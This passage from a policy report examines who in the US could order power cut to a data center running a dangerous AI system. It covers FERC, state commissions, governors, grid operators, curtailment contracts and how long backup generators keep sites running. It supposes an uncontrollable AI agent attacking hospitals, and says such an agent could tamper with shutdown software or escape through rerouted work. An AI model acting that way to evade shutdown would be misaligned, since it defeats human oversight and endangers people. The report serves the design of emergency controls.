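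## Who could order a cut in the rest of the United States, and could they act together?

In Texas, one commission and one grid operator cover most of the state, and both respond quickly to the governor. Elsewhere, the utility, the grid operator and the regulator may answer to different governments. The United States has nearly 3,000 electric utilities and about 65 balancing authorities, which are grid operators, large utilities and federal power agencies that each match electricity supply and demand in their own area.

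### Which government regulates which utility

Because the Federal Power Act leaves retail sales to the states, a data center's state usually decides the terms of its service and when the utility may cut it off. This is true even of a campus that takes power directly from a 230,000-volt interstate line.

State commissions mainly regulate the roughly 170 investor-owned utilities, which serve about seven in ten customers. Cities and other public bodies own nearly 2,000 utilities, and customers own about 800 cooperatives. A city council or an elected board usually makes the rules for these utilities and cooperatives, but Wisconsin's commission regulates city utilities and Virginia's regulates cooperatives.

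The federal government owns the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which sells power to local utilities in seven states and directly to some large industrial customers. No state commission regulates TVA, and FERC has little authority over its rates.

All of these utilities must follow the same mandatory reliability standards. When Congress created that system in 2005, it included city utilities, cooperatives and federal agencies.

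### FERC rejects PJM's curtailment plan

The October 2026 dispute over PJM shows how seriously FERC takes the line between federal and state authority. PJM's Connect and Manage plan, which it renamed the Interim Resource Adequacy Service, was meant to address a growing shortage of power plants. PJM expected peak demand to rise by about 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, about 30 of them from data centers. Its last two auctions for future generating capacity fell short by 6,623 MW and 6,831 MW, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*.

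On August 13, PJM asked FERC to approve the plan. It would have applied to new loads of at least 50 MW that entered service after June 1, 2027 without enough new generating capacity to cover their demand. If supplies ran low, PJM would have told utilities to reduce this uncovered load before cutting other customers. According to the American Public Power Association, each utility area's reduction would have been proportional to its share of the uncovered load. For example, if one area had 2,000 MW of uncovered load and another had 500 MW, a 1,000 MW reduction would have meant 800 MW in the first and 200 MW in the second.

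PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) puts the new step at the lowest of the three energy alert levels. PJM would have used it before calling on customers who are paid to reduce demand, and long before load shedding, the last of the ten steps in its chart. As with other forms of curtailment, data centers could have switched to their backup generators. They could also have been paid for the reduction, at up to half the rate PJM charges power plants that fail to deliver in an emergency.

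PJM tried to avoid a conflict with the states by letting them and the utilities choose which sites to cut. FERC rejected the plan anyway on October 9. The commissioners found that it appeared to place obligations directly on retail customers and dictate which of them would lose power. They also found that the payments appeared to be a retail rate, which states set, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, and that the plan appeared to discriminate against large loads.

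The jurisdiction problem would be at least as serious in an AI emergency. If PJM is not allowed to choose which retail customers to cut when the region is running out of power, FERC seems unlikely to approve a rule that lets PJM cut one data center when power is plentiful. The discrimination objection might be easier to answer. The Federal Power Act forbids only undue discrimination, and a campus running a dangerous AI system differs from its neighbors in a way that could justify treating it differently.

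FERC accepted PJM's registry of loads of 50 MW or more, which opened on October 12. Utilities must report the large customers they serve. As PJM proposed it, the registry would record each site's location, peak demand, planned growth and backup generation, including the type of fuel. An official planning an emergency cut would want nearly all of this. State regulators, utilities, FERC and PJM's market monitor would have access, subject to confidentiality rules, so a governor's office or the Department of Homeland Security would probably have to ask one of them for the information.

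The registry will miss many of the smaller sites that can serve a trained model, and the information PJM planned to collect would not show which AI systems a site is running.

One of the commissioners, David Rosner, thinks that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers in an emergency. He asked the states to write "clear rules for which customers should be curtailed first", according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. But he wants utilities to use those rules only when the grid needs them, after voluntary reductions have run out, so a state that followed his advice would still have no rule for an AI emergency when the grid had enough power.

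### What the grid operators proposed in November

In June, FERC ordered PJM and five other regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads. It claimed exclusive authority over how grid operators study requests for transmission service, but did not settle who controls other parts of connecting a large load, according to Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection To Revise Tariff To Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). The law firm White & Case reports that FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the orders left states' authority over retail sales unchanged.

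The operators filed their proposals on November 16. PJM wants to offer three kinds of transmission service that would let a customer connect sooner if it accepts curtailment under certain conditions. The customer would have to show it can cut its demand within five minutes. If it failed to follow an instruction, PJM would suspend the service for 120 days, and a second failure would end it, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026).

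FERC may be more likely to accept this than the rejected plan, because the customer would choose a form of transmission service instead of having a curtailment rule imposed on its retail supply. PJM has asked for several of its changes to take effect on March 16, 2027.

Southwest Power Pool proposes a service that reduces a site's demand to zero whenever the local price of power rises above $25 per megawatt-hour. New York's grid operator proposes several levels of service, including one that lets a site draw no power from the grid. California's would leave local utilities in charge of connections and add a temporary flexible option. New England's would require customers that want firm service to bring new power supplies.

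These services could give some sites practice at shutting down fast, but grid conditions and prices would trigger them. A data center could also seek firm service to avoid curtailment. It is unclear whether a grid operator may refuse to serve a large load. PJM's market monitor asked FERC to settle this, but FERC rejected the complaint as procedurally inadequate in March 2026, according to RTO Insider.

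### What a state commission can do

A state commission can decide which customers lose power first, set conditions in the utility's tariff (its published terms of service), or issue an emergency order.

Oregon has just done the first of these. In November 2026, its commission approved new terms for data centers served by Pacific Power, an investor-owned utility. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức (2026) reports that Pacific Power may reduce or cut off power to data centers before other customers when a heat wave or snowstorm overloads the grid. New and expanding data centers must also pay for all the infrastructure built to serve them. The terms should take effect on January 1, 2027.

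According to that account, the utility may cut data centers first only when the grid is in trouble, and even then it is not required to. The permission also covers only that utility. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, buy power from a public utility district, and many of Amazon's in eastern Oregon buy from a cooperative. Neither supplier needs the commission's approval for its terms of service.

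Indiana's existing rules are more promising. The state's commission lets an electric utility disconnect a customer without notice if a condition is dangerous to life or property, or if a court, the commission or another authorized public authority orders it. Neither ground mentions a power shortage. Many states have similar rules, which utilities use for hazards such as exposed wires and gas leaks.

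An AI agent attacking hospitals is dangerous to life, but a utility's lawyers might argue that the rule covers only electrical dangers on the customer's premises. An order from a public authority would avoid that argument. Another Indiana law lets the commission temporarily change a utility's service in an emergency, and the commission itself judges whether there is one. The emergency doesn't have to involve the grid. The commission has mostly used this power for rates, though, so a court might hesitate to uphold a disconnection.

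Commissions could make the authority explicit through tariffs. In 2025, Indiana's commission approved special terms for the largest customers of Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of AEP, including long contracts and minimum payments. It could add a clause letting the utility disconnect a site when a named official certifies that a computing system there threatens life. Data centers would know the rule before they connected, and the utility would have a much better defense if one sued. To apply the clause to existing customers, the commission would have to use its emergency power, which would be faster, or change the tariff for everyone after a hearing.

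### What a governor can do

Some governors have specific powers over energy emergencies, but these often have the same limitation as the federal law. Ohio's governor, for example, can declare an energy emergency only when a shortage threatens residents' health, safety or welfare. General emergency laws tend to be broader. Many, like the Texas Disaster Act, let the governor issue binding orders and take over private property, with compensation.

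California's Emergency Services Act covers extreme danger to people and property within the state, and lists cyberterrorism as one possible cause. During a state of emergency, the governor's orders have the force of law, and the governor can commandeer private property. The governor could probably use these powers to have a utility open a breaker if an AI system was attacking California hospitals. Lawyers could argue about whether an attack with no human terrorist behind it counts as cyberterrorism, but the list only gives examples.

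California is also studying a shutoff for AI. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order that set up a panel of experts to draft an AI safety guide. The panel must consider, among other options, a kill switch that would completely halt an advanced AI system, according to The Indian Express (2026). Two years earlier, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to build one.

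The reported terms of the order concern the AI systems and do not mention electricity. They give no official a new power to cut off a data center, and the panel's recommendations would need further action to become binding. The panel could still recommend that the state's utilities agree on a procedure for emergency cuts. Newsom's existing emergency powers are much more useful for cutting power to a data center than anything in the order.

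State emergency laws can usually bind a city utility or a cooperative, but a governor cannot give orders to a federal utility such as the TVA, because a state has no power to direct a federal agency unless Congress allows it.

### The fastest order on the grid

The United States has about a dozen reliability coordinators, which can act much faster than any regulator. Each one watches the high-voltage grid over a wide area and can order utilities to act when the grid is at risk. PJM is the coordinator for its own region, and the TVA and Southern Company are coordinators in the Southeast.

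Under NERC's standards, a coordinator can order a utility to shed load, and the utility must comply unless doing so would be unsafe, physically impossible or illegal. If lines are so overloaded that a failure could cause a widespread blackout, the standards allow at most 30 minutes to fix the problem. A utility that refuses could face penalties of more than $1 million a day.

The need for authority to order power cuts became clear in August 2003, when a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators concluded that shedding roughly 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented it, but nobody gave the order in time.

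On May 25, 2025, MISO, the grid operator and reliability coordinator for much of the Midwest and South, ordered utilities in southeastern Louisiana to cut power to some customers so that transmission lines would not overload, though there was no region-wide shortage. About 100,000 customers lost power, most with little or no warning.

This is close to what an AI emergency would require, because one phone call can cut power to part of a city within minutes. When a line is overloaded, the location of the cut matters, so a coordinator might have good reason to choose a particular campus. If an AI agent was making a campus's demand swing violently enough to endanger the grid, the coordinator could tell the utility to disconnect the campus, which would probably be the quickest lawful way to stop it.

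Attacks on hospitals would not meet the test, however, because the standards cover only grid reliability. Grid operators' tariffs often protect them from lawsuits over reliability decisions, but usually not from those over intentional misconduct. A coordinator that invented a grid problem to stop a data center might lose that protection.

The coordinators' instructions also go to utilities and power plants, and most data centers are not yet on NERC's register of companies that must follow its standards. That could change, because the July order requires both new standards for large loads and criteria for which ones to register, according to FERC (2026). Registration might let a coordinator instruct a data center directly, but still only to protect the grid.

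### One developer, four states

Suppose a developer is running an AI agent at four data centers, and on a mild weekday the agent begins attacking hospitals in Ohio and Pennsylvania. The developer cannot stop it and the companies hosting it refuse to shut down. At 2 p.m., federal officials ask for all four sites to lose power. Each site has a different kind of utility:

| Site | Who to call | Most useful power | Where the chain may break |
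|---|---|---|---|
| Indiana, investor-owned utility | Indiana Michigan Power, PJM, the state commission | The rule on disconnecting without notice, or an emergency commission order | The utility may want an order first |
| Georgia, cooperative | The cooperative, Georgia System Operations, Southern Company, the governor | The governor's emergency powers | The victims are in other states |
| California, city utility | Silicon Valley Power, California's grid operator, the city manager | The city's control of its own utility | The city may fear a lawsuit |
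| Alabama, served directly by the TVA | The TVA | The TVA's contract with the data center | The contract may allow cuts only for grid problems |

That makes eleven organizations or officials, and the list leaves out the federal side.

Indiana has the strongest legal position. Its rule about danger to life does not require the victims to be in Indiana, and the commission could issue an order if the utility wanted one. But commissions normally make decisions at scheduled public meetings, and an emergency order could take hours or a day to arrange. If the utility acted on its own, it could have the power off before 3 p.m.

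In Georgia, the state commission has little authority over the cooperative's service, so the request would go to the governor. Georgia's emergency law covers human-caused emergencies that affect the state. As in Texas, the governor's lawyers would have to connect attacks on Ohio hospitals to their own state. They could argue that the agent's presence in a Georgia data center is enough. If the governor agreed, the order would go to the cooperative or to Georgia System Operations, which runs the control center for most of the state's cooperatives. Southern Company, the reliability coordinator, would need a warning.

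Silicon Valley Power belongs to the city of Santa Clara and serves dozens of data centers. The city manager can reach its control room with one call and does not need the state commission's permission. Deciding to order a cut would be harder, because the city earns money from the data center and could face a large claim for damages if the officials had named the wrong site. If the city refused, the state could step in, but the governor can use emergency powers only when there is danger within California.

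The TVA is the simplest to reach because it is the utility, balancing authority and reliability coordinator. It can also act quickly. During a winter storm in December 2022, it ordered local utilities to cut demand for the first time in its history, and some began rolling blackouts. Its managers would probably check whether the data center's contract allowed them to disconnect it, and the White House could press them to go ahead.

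If the Indiana and Alabama sites lost power by 4 p.m., Santa Clara agreed in the evening, and Georgia's governor signed an order the next morning, the agent would keep running somewhere for most of a day. The shutdown would not be complete until the slowest state acted, which would give the agent's operators, or the agent itself, plenty of warning.

The governors of Ohio and Pennsylvania have the strongest reason to act but no authority over any of the four switches. They could declare their own emergencies and ask the other states for help. All 50 states belong to the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which lets states send each other personnel and equipment in a disaster. The compact was written for events like hurricanes, and it doesn't clearly allow one governor to cut off a customer because another governor asked.

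The Energy Secretary is the only official who might reach all four sites with one order. But three of the sites depend on a cooperative, a city and the TVA, which might claim exemption from section 202(c), and if the grid were healthy, the order could be challenged at all four sites. Reliability coordinators' orders would bind all four utilities, but four different coordinators would have to issue them, and none would have a grid problem to solve.

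### Could the states prepare a joint response?

States can agree on policy for data centers when they have time. All 13 governors in PJM's region have committed to steering the cost of new power plants toward data centers that neither bring their own capacity nor agree to curtailment, according to The National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). That agreement is about who pays, and it did not have to take effect within hours, as an emergency cut would.

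A better model might be a common rule that each state adopts separately. It would require a utility to disconnect a site when a named state or federal official certifies that a computing system there is an immediate danger to life, whether in that state or elsewhere. Every state could use the same wording, form and method of verifying the caller's identity. State legislatures would have to extend the rule to cooperatives and city utilities where the state's utility commission has no authority over them.

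The control rooms can already contact each other. Reliability coordinators share information about problems on neighboring grids, and NERC runs a center that warns utilities about cyberattacks. Either channel could alert grid operators that an order was coming, giving them time to prepare for several losses of demand at once, but a dispatcher would still need legal authority to open the breaker.

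The TVA could act first because it writes its own contracts with the customers it serves directly, and its board could add a clause on AI emergencies without waiting for a state commission. It could also negotiate similar terms with the local utilities that buy its power, including the city utility in Memphis. Existing customers might object to a mid-contract change, so the clause would probably apply first to new data centers and those asking for more power.

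## Do interruptible and demand-response contracts give anyone a stop button?

If the TVA added an AI emergency clause to its contracts, it would build on agreements utilities already sign. Many large customers promise to use less power when the grid is under strain, and AI companies have begun to do so too. These contracts look useful as an emergency stop because the customer has already agreed to the cut and the notice can be as short as a few minutes. But they usually cover only part of a site's demand and apply only while the grid is in trouble.

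### Who can call for a cut

Interruptible tariffs are the oldest type. A steel mill, for example, pays less for electricity, and in return the utility may tell it to cut back during a shortage. Under Georgia Power's *Curtailable Load Rider Schedule* (2025), customers earn credits for reducing demand "during periods of extreme supply and demand conditions".

Grid operators run their own demand-response programs. Customers often join through an aggregator, a company that signs up many sites, promises the grid operator a total reduction, and pays if the total falls short.

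Under a flexible-connection agreement, a customer accepts curtailment in return for connecting sooner, rather than for a discount. The curtailment terms apply until the grid can guarantee the customer's supply. In June 2026, FERC approved a service of this kind from Southwest Power Pool (SPP), the grid operator for much of the central US. It lasts up to seven years while the customer arranges firm (guaranteed) service, according to Utility Dive.

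The table compares one example of each type. PJM filed its proposal for flexible service in November 2026, and FERC has not yet approved it.

| | Georgia Power's interruptible tariff | PJM's emergency demand response | PJM's proposed flexible service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who calls | The utility | PJM, often through an aggregator | PJM |
| Grounds | Extreme supply and demand conditions | A regional shortage, actual or expected | Specified grid conditions |
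| Notice | At least 30 minutes | 30 minutes, or up to two hours for slower sites | Five minutes |
| Hours a year | A maximum agreed with each customer | No limit on the number of calls | Depends on grid conditions |
| Penalty for refusal | A charge, and possibly a termination fee | A charge for the shortfall | A 120-day suspension, then loss of the service |

Terms vary by region, and Holland & Knight points out that the November filings will not produce a single national tariff.

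No government official can trigger any of these contracts, and on a healthy grid the utility or grid operator would have no grounds to do so either. SPP's service comes closest to an exception, because SPP may curtail it during grid emergencies or "other unforeseen conditions", as quoted by Energy Central. A court would probably read that phrase as covering only unforeseen conditions on the grid, because SPP is selling a transmission service, even though a dangerous AI agent would also be unforeseen.

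The cuts are also rare. Varun Sivaram, founder of Emerald AI, which makes software that adjusts data centers' power use, told Fortune (2025) that the centers would need to be flexible less than 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year.

### What Georgia Power can and cannot do

Suppose a campus that normally draws 1,000 MW joined Georgia Power's interruptible tariff with a "firm demand level" of 700 MW. When the utility called for a cut, the campus would have at least 30 minutes to bring its demand below 700 MW, and would have to keep it there for up to the number of hours in its agreement. It would also have to show once a year that it could do this, unless it had recently complied with a real call.

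If the campus ignored the call, Georgia Power could impose a "compliance incentive", a charge based on the value the utility had lost. It could also end the discount arrangement, recover credits it had overpaid, and possibly bill the campus for replacing the promised reduction over the next five years. These penalties could be expensive, but the tariff does not give Georgia Power a right to open the breaker on a customer that refuses, so the campus would keep its electricity.

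Georgia Power has a much larger agreement with OpenAI, which plans a campus in Effingham County that will need about 3,200 MW. Under the 25-year contract, the utility will have "the ability to reduce energy delivered to the OpenAI facility during certain times", according to Georgia Power (2026). It will be able to cut up to 1,000 MW to support the grid. The full cut would leave about 2,200 MW, well above what any AI campus draws today.

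The announcement also describes OpenAI reducing its own power use, so it is unclear whether Georgia Power could make the cut without OpenAI's help. Neither company has disclosed how many hours a year the cuts could last, how often they could happen, or how much notice OpenAI would get, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI lanza en Estados Unidos un programa para aliviar la red eléctrica*. CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center* reports that the state commission's staff reviewed the contract and declined to object, and that the commissioners held no public vote. Service will begin in 2028.

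### Who turns the power down

A utility could reduce a site's load itself by opening breakers, if the contract allowed it and the site's wiring let parts of the site be disconnected separately. Some large industrial customers in Texas go further and sell ERCOT an automatic cut, in which a relay disconnects them within about half a second if the grid's frequency falls to 59.7 Hz. The customer's staff don't have to decide anything, but the relay responds only to frequency, so it would never operate while the grid's frequency is normal.

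AI companies generally prefer to reduce their power use through software. Google's 2025 agreements with Indiana Michigan Power and the TVA require it to scale back power use "when called upon by the electric utilities", according to Cyprus Mail's *Google agrees to curb power use for AI data centers* (2025). Google decides how to do this. It says in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that it can "limit or shift a portion" of its machine-learning work. It has since signed contracts with Entergy Arkansas, Minnesota Power and DTE Energy that include demand response.

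Latitude Media's *Google expands demand response to target machine learning workloads* reports that Google tested the method with Omaha's public utility during three grid emergencies in 2024. Under the Indiana contract, Google will delay non-urgent tasks at a planned $2 billion data center in Fort Wayne, but Levy reports that important details are not public. So an official in Indiana could not tell from the public record how much of the site would stop.

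SPP says that customers on its conditional service could have their power curtailed, or lose it in extreme circumstances.

### What the trials showed

Emerald AI has run the three best-documented trials of AI clusters cutting power on request. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, at an Oracle data center in Phoenix. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes the other two.

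| Trial | Size | Reduction | Duration | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, May 2025 | 256 processors | 25% | Three hours | Flexible jobs slowed or paused, real-time services unaffected |
| London, December 2025 | 96 processors, 130 kW | 10–40% | Up to ten hours | Priority jobs ran at nearly full speed, others waited |
| Virginia to Illinois | 80 processors, 60 kW at each site | Each Virginia processor limited to 375 watts | Three hours | Some requests moved to Illinois, and replies began slightly later |

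In Phoenix, the team sorted jobs into four classes by how much slowdown their users would accept: none, 10%, 25% or 50%. The software then limited the processors' power, paused jobs, or gave jobs fewer processors. It met the utilities' targets in both main events and in a reenactment of California's August 2020 power emergency.

The London test was harder because some requests arrived without warning. National Grid, which owns the transmission network in England and Wales, and the research group EPRI sent instructions through a remote portal, and the software carried them out. In one surprise test, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. In others, it made a 40% cut in about a minute. Over five days, the cluster received more than 200 power targets and met them all.

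The portal is the most relevant part for an emergency stop because someone outside the data center could use it to slow the computers in less than a minute. A similar channel could carry an instruction to stop completely. But unlike the utility's breaker, it would depend on the data center's own software, which a hostile owner could switch off and a capable AI system might tamper with.

The results also call for some caution because most of the authors work for Emerald AI, which sells the software, and the tests were very small. The 1,000 MW that OpenAI has promised in Georgia is about 7,700 times the power of the London cluster. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that larger sites would need to coordinate computing with cooling and electrical equipment. CNA's October 2026 explainer *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions* says that most efforts so far are pilots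 or one-off deals. Most data centers that EPRI surveyed reported that they could reduce peak power by 10–30%.

A bigger problem for an emergency stop is that the software slows flexible work first. In Phoenix it slowed training and other flexible jobs but left real-time services alone. An AI agent hacking into hospitals would probably be running as a real-time service, so it could be among the last things to slow down. Limiting a processor's power also tends to reduce its computing by less than its electricity use. A 25% power cut might barely affect the agent.

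### Drawing less without computing less

Nearly all of these contracts measure the power a customer takes from the grid. Georgia Power's interruptible tariff requires the customer's "measured demand" to stay below the agreed level but doesn't specify how the customer must do this. The campus in the earlier example could meet its target by starting 300 MW of its own generators, without shutting down any computers.

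Another of the utility's tariffs makes this explicit. Georgia Power (2025) offers credit for "demand reduction through a dispatchable Distributed Energy Resource", meaning a power source the customer owns and can start on request. A companion tariff pays customers when the utility uses their generators to supply the grid, and it requires a firm fuel supply. This makes sense for preventing blackouts, but in an AI emergency it would mean the utility had been paying the site to prepare to run without grid power.

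FERC has taken a similar approach to PJM's new transmission services, which customers with generation behind the meter can use, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026). OpenAI's national Grid Protectors program, announced in November, also allows batteries and on-site generation (NetNewsLedger's *OpenAI offers to reduce data-centre demand when power grids are strained* (2026)). How long a site could run on its own power depends on its fuel and equipment, but most demand-response calls last only a few hours.

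A company can also move the work to another data center. In the trial between Ashburn, Virginia, and Chicago, the team lowered the power limit on the Ashburn processors over 15 minutes and held it there for three hours. When Ashburn slowed, the load balancer, which assigns each request to a cluster, sent more requests to Chicago. Power use in Chicago rose by 3.1 kW. In Ashburn, the average wait for the start of a reply grew by about 30 milliseconds, which a user would hardly notice. Williams and colleagues describe this as moving 10% of live traffic, although a benchmarking tool generated the requests.

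The work moved automatically during the test. Services that run in several places often reroute requests this way so that a failure at one site doesn't interrupt users. If a utility cut off a campus that was serving a dangerous model, the same kind of software could keep the model available from another state without any help from the model.

A data center could in principle meet a grid obligation by paying thousands of households to use less electricity while its own computers ran at full power. Power Magazine's *‘Flexibility-as-a-Service’ Gains U.S. Foothold With New Voltus–Octopus Partnership* describes a plan to pool home thermostats, electric cars and batteries and offer the combined capacity to data centers, utilities and others.

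### A clause that would work as a stop

The emergency clause suggested earlier for Indiana's tariff could also go into any of these contracts, with added terms on generators and on restoring power. It might read:

> If the named official certifies that a computing system at this site endangers life, the utility may disconnect the whole site without notice, whatever the condition of the grid. The customer must keep its generators off and must not move the affected work elsewhere. The utility will restore power when the official confirms in writing that the danger has passed.

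The first sentence matters most, because the utility could carry it out alone. A financial penalty would not be enough, because an owner might prefer to pay a large fine and keep running. A gigawatt campus that rented out 600,000 processors at $3 an hour each would earn about $43 million a day.

The rule on generators would be harder to enforce if the owner refused to cooperate. The contract could require a lockable switch between the generators and the computers and give the utility the right to enter the site and use it. A utility such as Georgia Power could not check whether work had moved elsewhere, because it monitors only electricity use. The official would have to notify the company's other hosts, and probably its network providers, at the same time.

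Many campuses have several tenants, so the landlord would need lease terms that match its interruptible power contract. Otherwise, a power cut could put it in breach of its lease with every tenant in the building.

Data center operators would want something in return. Semafor's *Data centers’ new strategy to reduce power crunch* (2026) reports that they usually get cash or "express access to the grid" for agreeing to use less power at busy times. Faster access is probably the better offer, because a company waiting years for a connection may value it far more than a credit on its bill. The clause would have to outlast the temporary service, though. If it were attached to SPP's arrangement, for instance, it could end after seven years, when the site might be at its largest.

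The company would also want a narrow trigger, limits on the official's power to delegate the decision, and compensation for a mistaken cut. Compensation would be hard to negotiate because, at $60 per megawatt-hour, the utility would lose only about $1.4 million a day in sales from a gigawatt campus, while its customer could claim many times that. Few utilities would accept the clause unless the government covered such claims or a law protected them from liability.

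Regulators can ask for such terms when they review new contracts. In Georgia, the commission's staff attached ratepayer protections and transparency provisions when it approved the OpenAI deal (Kann and Swartz, 2026, *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved*). The staff could seek an emergency clause in the next large contract, and OpenAI and Georgia Power could add one to theirs before the campus starts drawing power in 2028.

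## How long can a data center run after the grid is cut?

An emergency clause could give a utility the right to cut a data center's grid power, but almost every data center has another source of power that can keep its computers running. Depending on the site, a cut could stop the AI system within a second, after a day or two when the fuel runs out, or not at all.

### What takes over when the breaker opens

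The first backup is an uninterruptible power supply, whose batteries can typically carry the whole load for about five minutes while the generators start. A building that draws 100 MW uses about 8 megawatt-hours (MWh) in that time, which two or three batteries the size of shipping containers could supply.

Diesel generators usually start within seconds and take over within a minute or so. A large one produces 2 to 3 MW, so a 100 MW building needs about 40 of them, counting spares. At 3 MW each, the 238 generators in the plans for one of Anthropic's sites would supply about 700 MW. Generators have to power both the computers and the cooling, because a liquid-cooled rack overheats within minutes if the pumps stop. Operators commonly store a day or two of fuel. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, requires at least 12 hours.

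Some campuses also have power plants that run every day, such as gas turbines, gas engines or fuel cells. These are often paired with large batteries, which smooth out changes in demand and can power the campus for a few hours. Plants that burn pipeline gas don't rely on stored fuel, so they can run for as long as the gas keeps flowing.

AI training halls often have less backup power than ordinary data centers. A training run that is cut off loses only the work since its last checkpoint, and no customers are waiting for it. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta has no on-site generators or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI processors, because the local grid is reliable enough. Cutting grid power there would stop the processors immediately.

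Operators have more reason to pay for full backup power in data centers that serve models, since users notice an outage within seconds. An AI agent attacking hospitals would probably be running in one of these data centers, which are harder to stop by cutting grid power.

### How many hours does the fuel last?

The basic calculation needs three numbers:

hours = (liters stored × kilowatt-hours per liter) / load in kilowatts

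A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that into electricity, so each liter delivers about 4 kilowatt-hours. Suppose a 100 MW building has 40 generators, each with a 20,000-liter tank, for a total of 800,000 liters. The generators burn about 25,000 liters an hour to power the building, so the fuel lasts about 32 hours.

With deliveries, the tanks drain only by the difference between what the generators burn and what the trucks bring:

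hours = liters stored / (liters burned per hour − liters delivered per hour)

A road tanker carries about 30,000 liters. Ten tankers a day would deliver 12,500 liters an hour, half of what the generators burn, and double the running time to 64 hours. Twenty a day would replace all the fuel burned.

| Load on the generators | Tankers a day | How long the fuel lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | None | 32 hours |
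| 100 MW | 10 | 64 hours |
| 100 MW | 20 | No limit from fuel |
| 10 MW | None | 320 hours, about 13 days |

The last row matters most for an emergency stop, because an owner determined to keep one AI system running would switch off everything else in the building. Ten megawatts, including cooling, would run about 5,000 processors, and running a trained model takes far less hardware than training it. The staff could run a few generators at a time and switch to others as the tanks emptied.

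Refueling gets harder as sites get bigger. A campus running on a gigawatt of diesel power would need 200 tankers a day, or one every seven minutes. Police could easily find and stop that many trucks, and few fuel suppliers could send them at short notice.

These figures are based on every generator working, but some fail to start. Manufacturers also design standby units to run a few hundred hours a year, so a site that ran on them for weeks would lose some to breakdowns and maintenance.

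### A gigawatt campus with 300 MW of turbines

Suppose a campus draws 1,000 MW and has ten gas turbines of 30 MW each, which normally supply part of its demand. When the utility opens its breakers, the load on the turbines jumps to more than three times what they can carry. They would slow down, and protective relays would disconnect them within seconds unless the campus dropped most of its load first. Batteries allow time for this by powering the computers while the control system selects what to switch off.

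The turbines can then run without the grid only if the company built them to do so. A generator on the grid follows a frequency that thousands of machines set together, but one running alone has to set its own, which requires different controls. Many on-site plants also shut down automatically when the grid is cut, so they don't energize a line that a crew is repairing. To restart, a turbine then needs power from a battery or a diesel generator. A company that installed turbines to lower its electricity bill may have skipped this equipment, but one that installed them because the utility couldn't supply enough power probably has it.

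An islanded site also has to cope with sharp swings in demand, which can happen within seconds because thousands of processors start and pause together during training. At 3 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy per gigawatt of capacity, ten turbines store about 0.9 gigawatt-seconds. If demand suddenly rose by 100 MW, the frequency would begin to fall at 0.1 × 60 / (2 × 0.9), or about 3.3 Hz per second, by the formula used earlier for the grid. That is around 20 times as fast as the initial change after the whole Texas grid loses a gigawatt of demand.

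Fast batteries can absorb these swings, but doing so adds wear. Malik (2026) describes the damage at existing sites in *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers*. Batteries, generators and cooling units have malfunctioned or worn out early, according to the OECD's *AI-Induced Power Fluctuations Damage Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents. A data center cut off from the grid would depend on this same equipment.

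If the island holds, the turbines could power about 30% of the campus, or 27% with one turbine in reserve. The campus could keep a larger share of its computing by limiting the power each processor uses. If a processor at half power still did 70% of its normal work, the campus could run 60% of its processors that way and keep about 42% of its computing. The real figure would be somewhat lower because pumps and network equipment also need power.

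Even without such limits, 300 MW would run about 150,000 processors. Epoch estimated that Grok 4's training run used the equivalent of about 100,000 older chips. A campus that had lost 70% of its supply could therefore still train a very capable model.

The Stargate campus in Abilene has almost the same proportions. Its state air permit covers about 360 MW of gas turbines, 30% of the campus's expected peak.

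Diesel generators for the other 700 MW would let the whole campus run until their tanks were empty. After that, the campus could run only as much as the turbines could power.

### How much on-site generation is there?

The best counts of planned data centers that intend to supply their own electricity differ because they measure different things. *White House wins pledge from tech firms* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Cleanview, a research firm that tracks energy projects, found 46 such data centers. Together they come to about 56 gigawatts (GW), roughly 30% of all planned US data center capacity. Companies announced about 50 GW of that in 2025.

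The risk analysis firm Occam Edge uses a narrower definition and tracks 12 projects where on-site power is the main supply, with about 10.6 GW of announced capacity, according to Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). Both counts cover planned projects, some of which will shrink or never open. Nobody appears to publish a reliable total for what is already running.

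Plans for on-site power are in trouble in some places. In July, New Mexico's top land official rejected a gas pipeline for the fuel cells that were to power Project Jupiter, a 2.5 GW Stargate campus, which could delay the project by years. Companies are still investing in on-site power. Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on on-site gas turbines, according to TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x*. The article also cites an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that up to 58% of data centers' power would have to come from sources other than the grid if they keep growing at the current rate without drawing more from it.

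The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026) estimates that the United States has more than 35 GW of unused backup generation. The order covered data centers and other major facilities, so the estimate probably includes factories and other sites as well. It indicates how much demand could continue after utilities cut grid power to stop an AI system.

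Whether any of these projects connects to the grid matters for an emergency stop, because opening the utility's breaker has no effect on a data center without a grid connection.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

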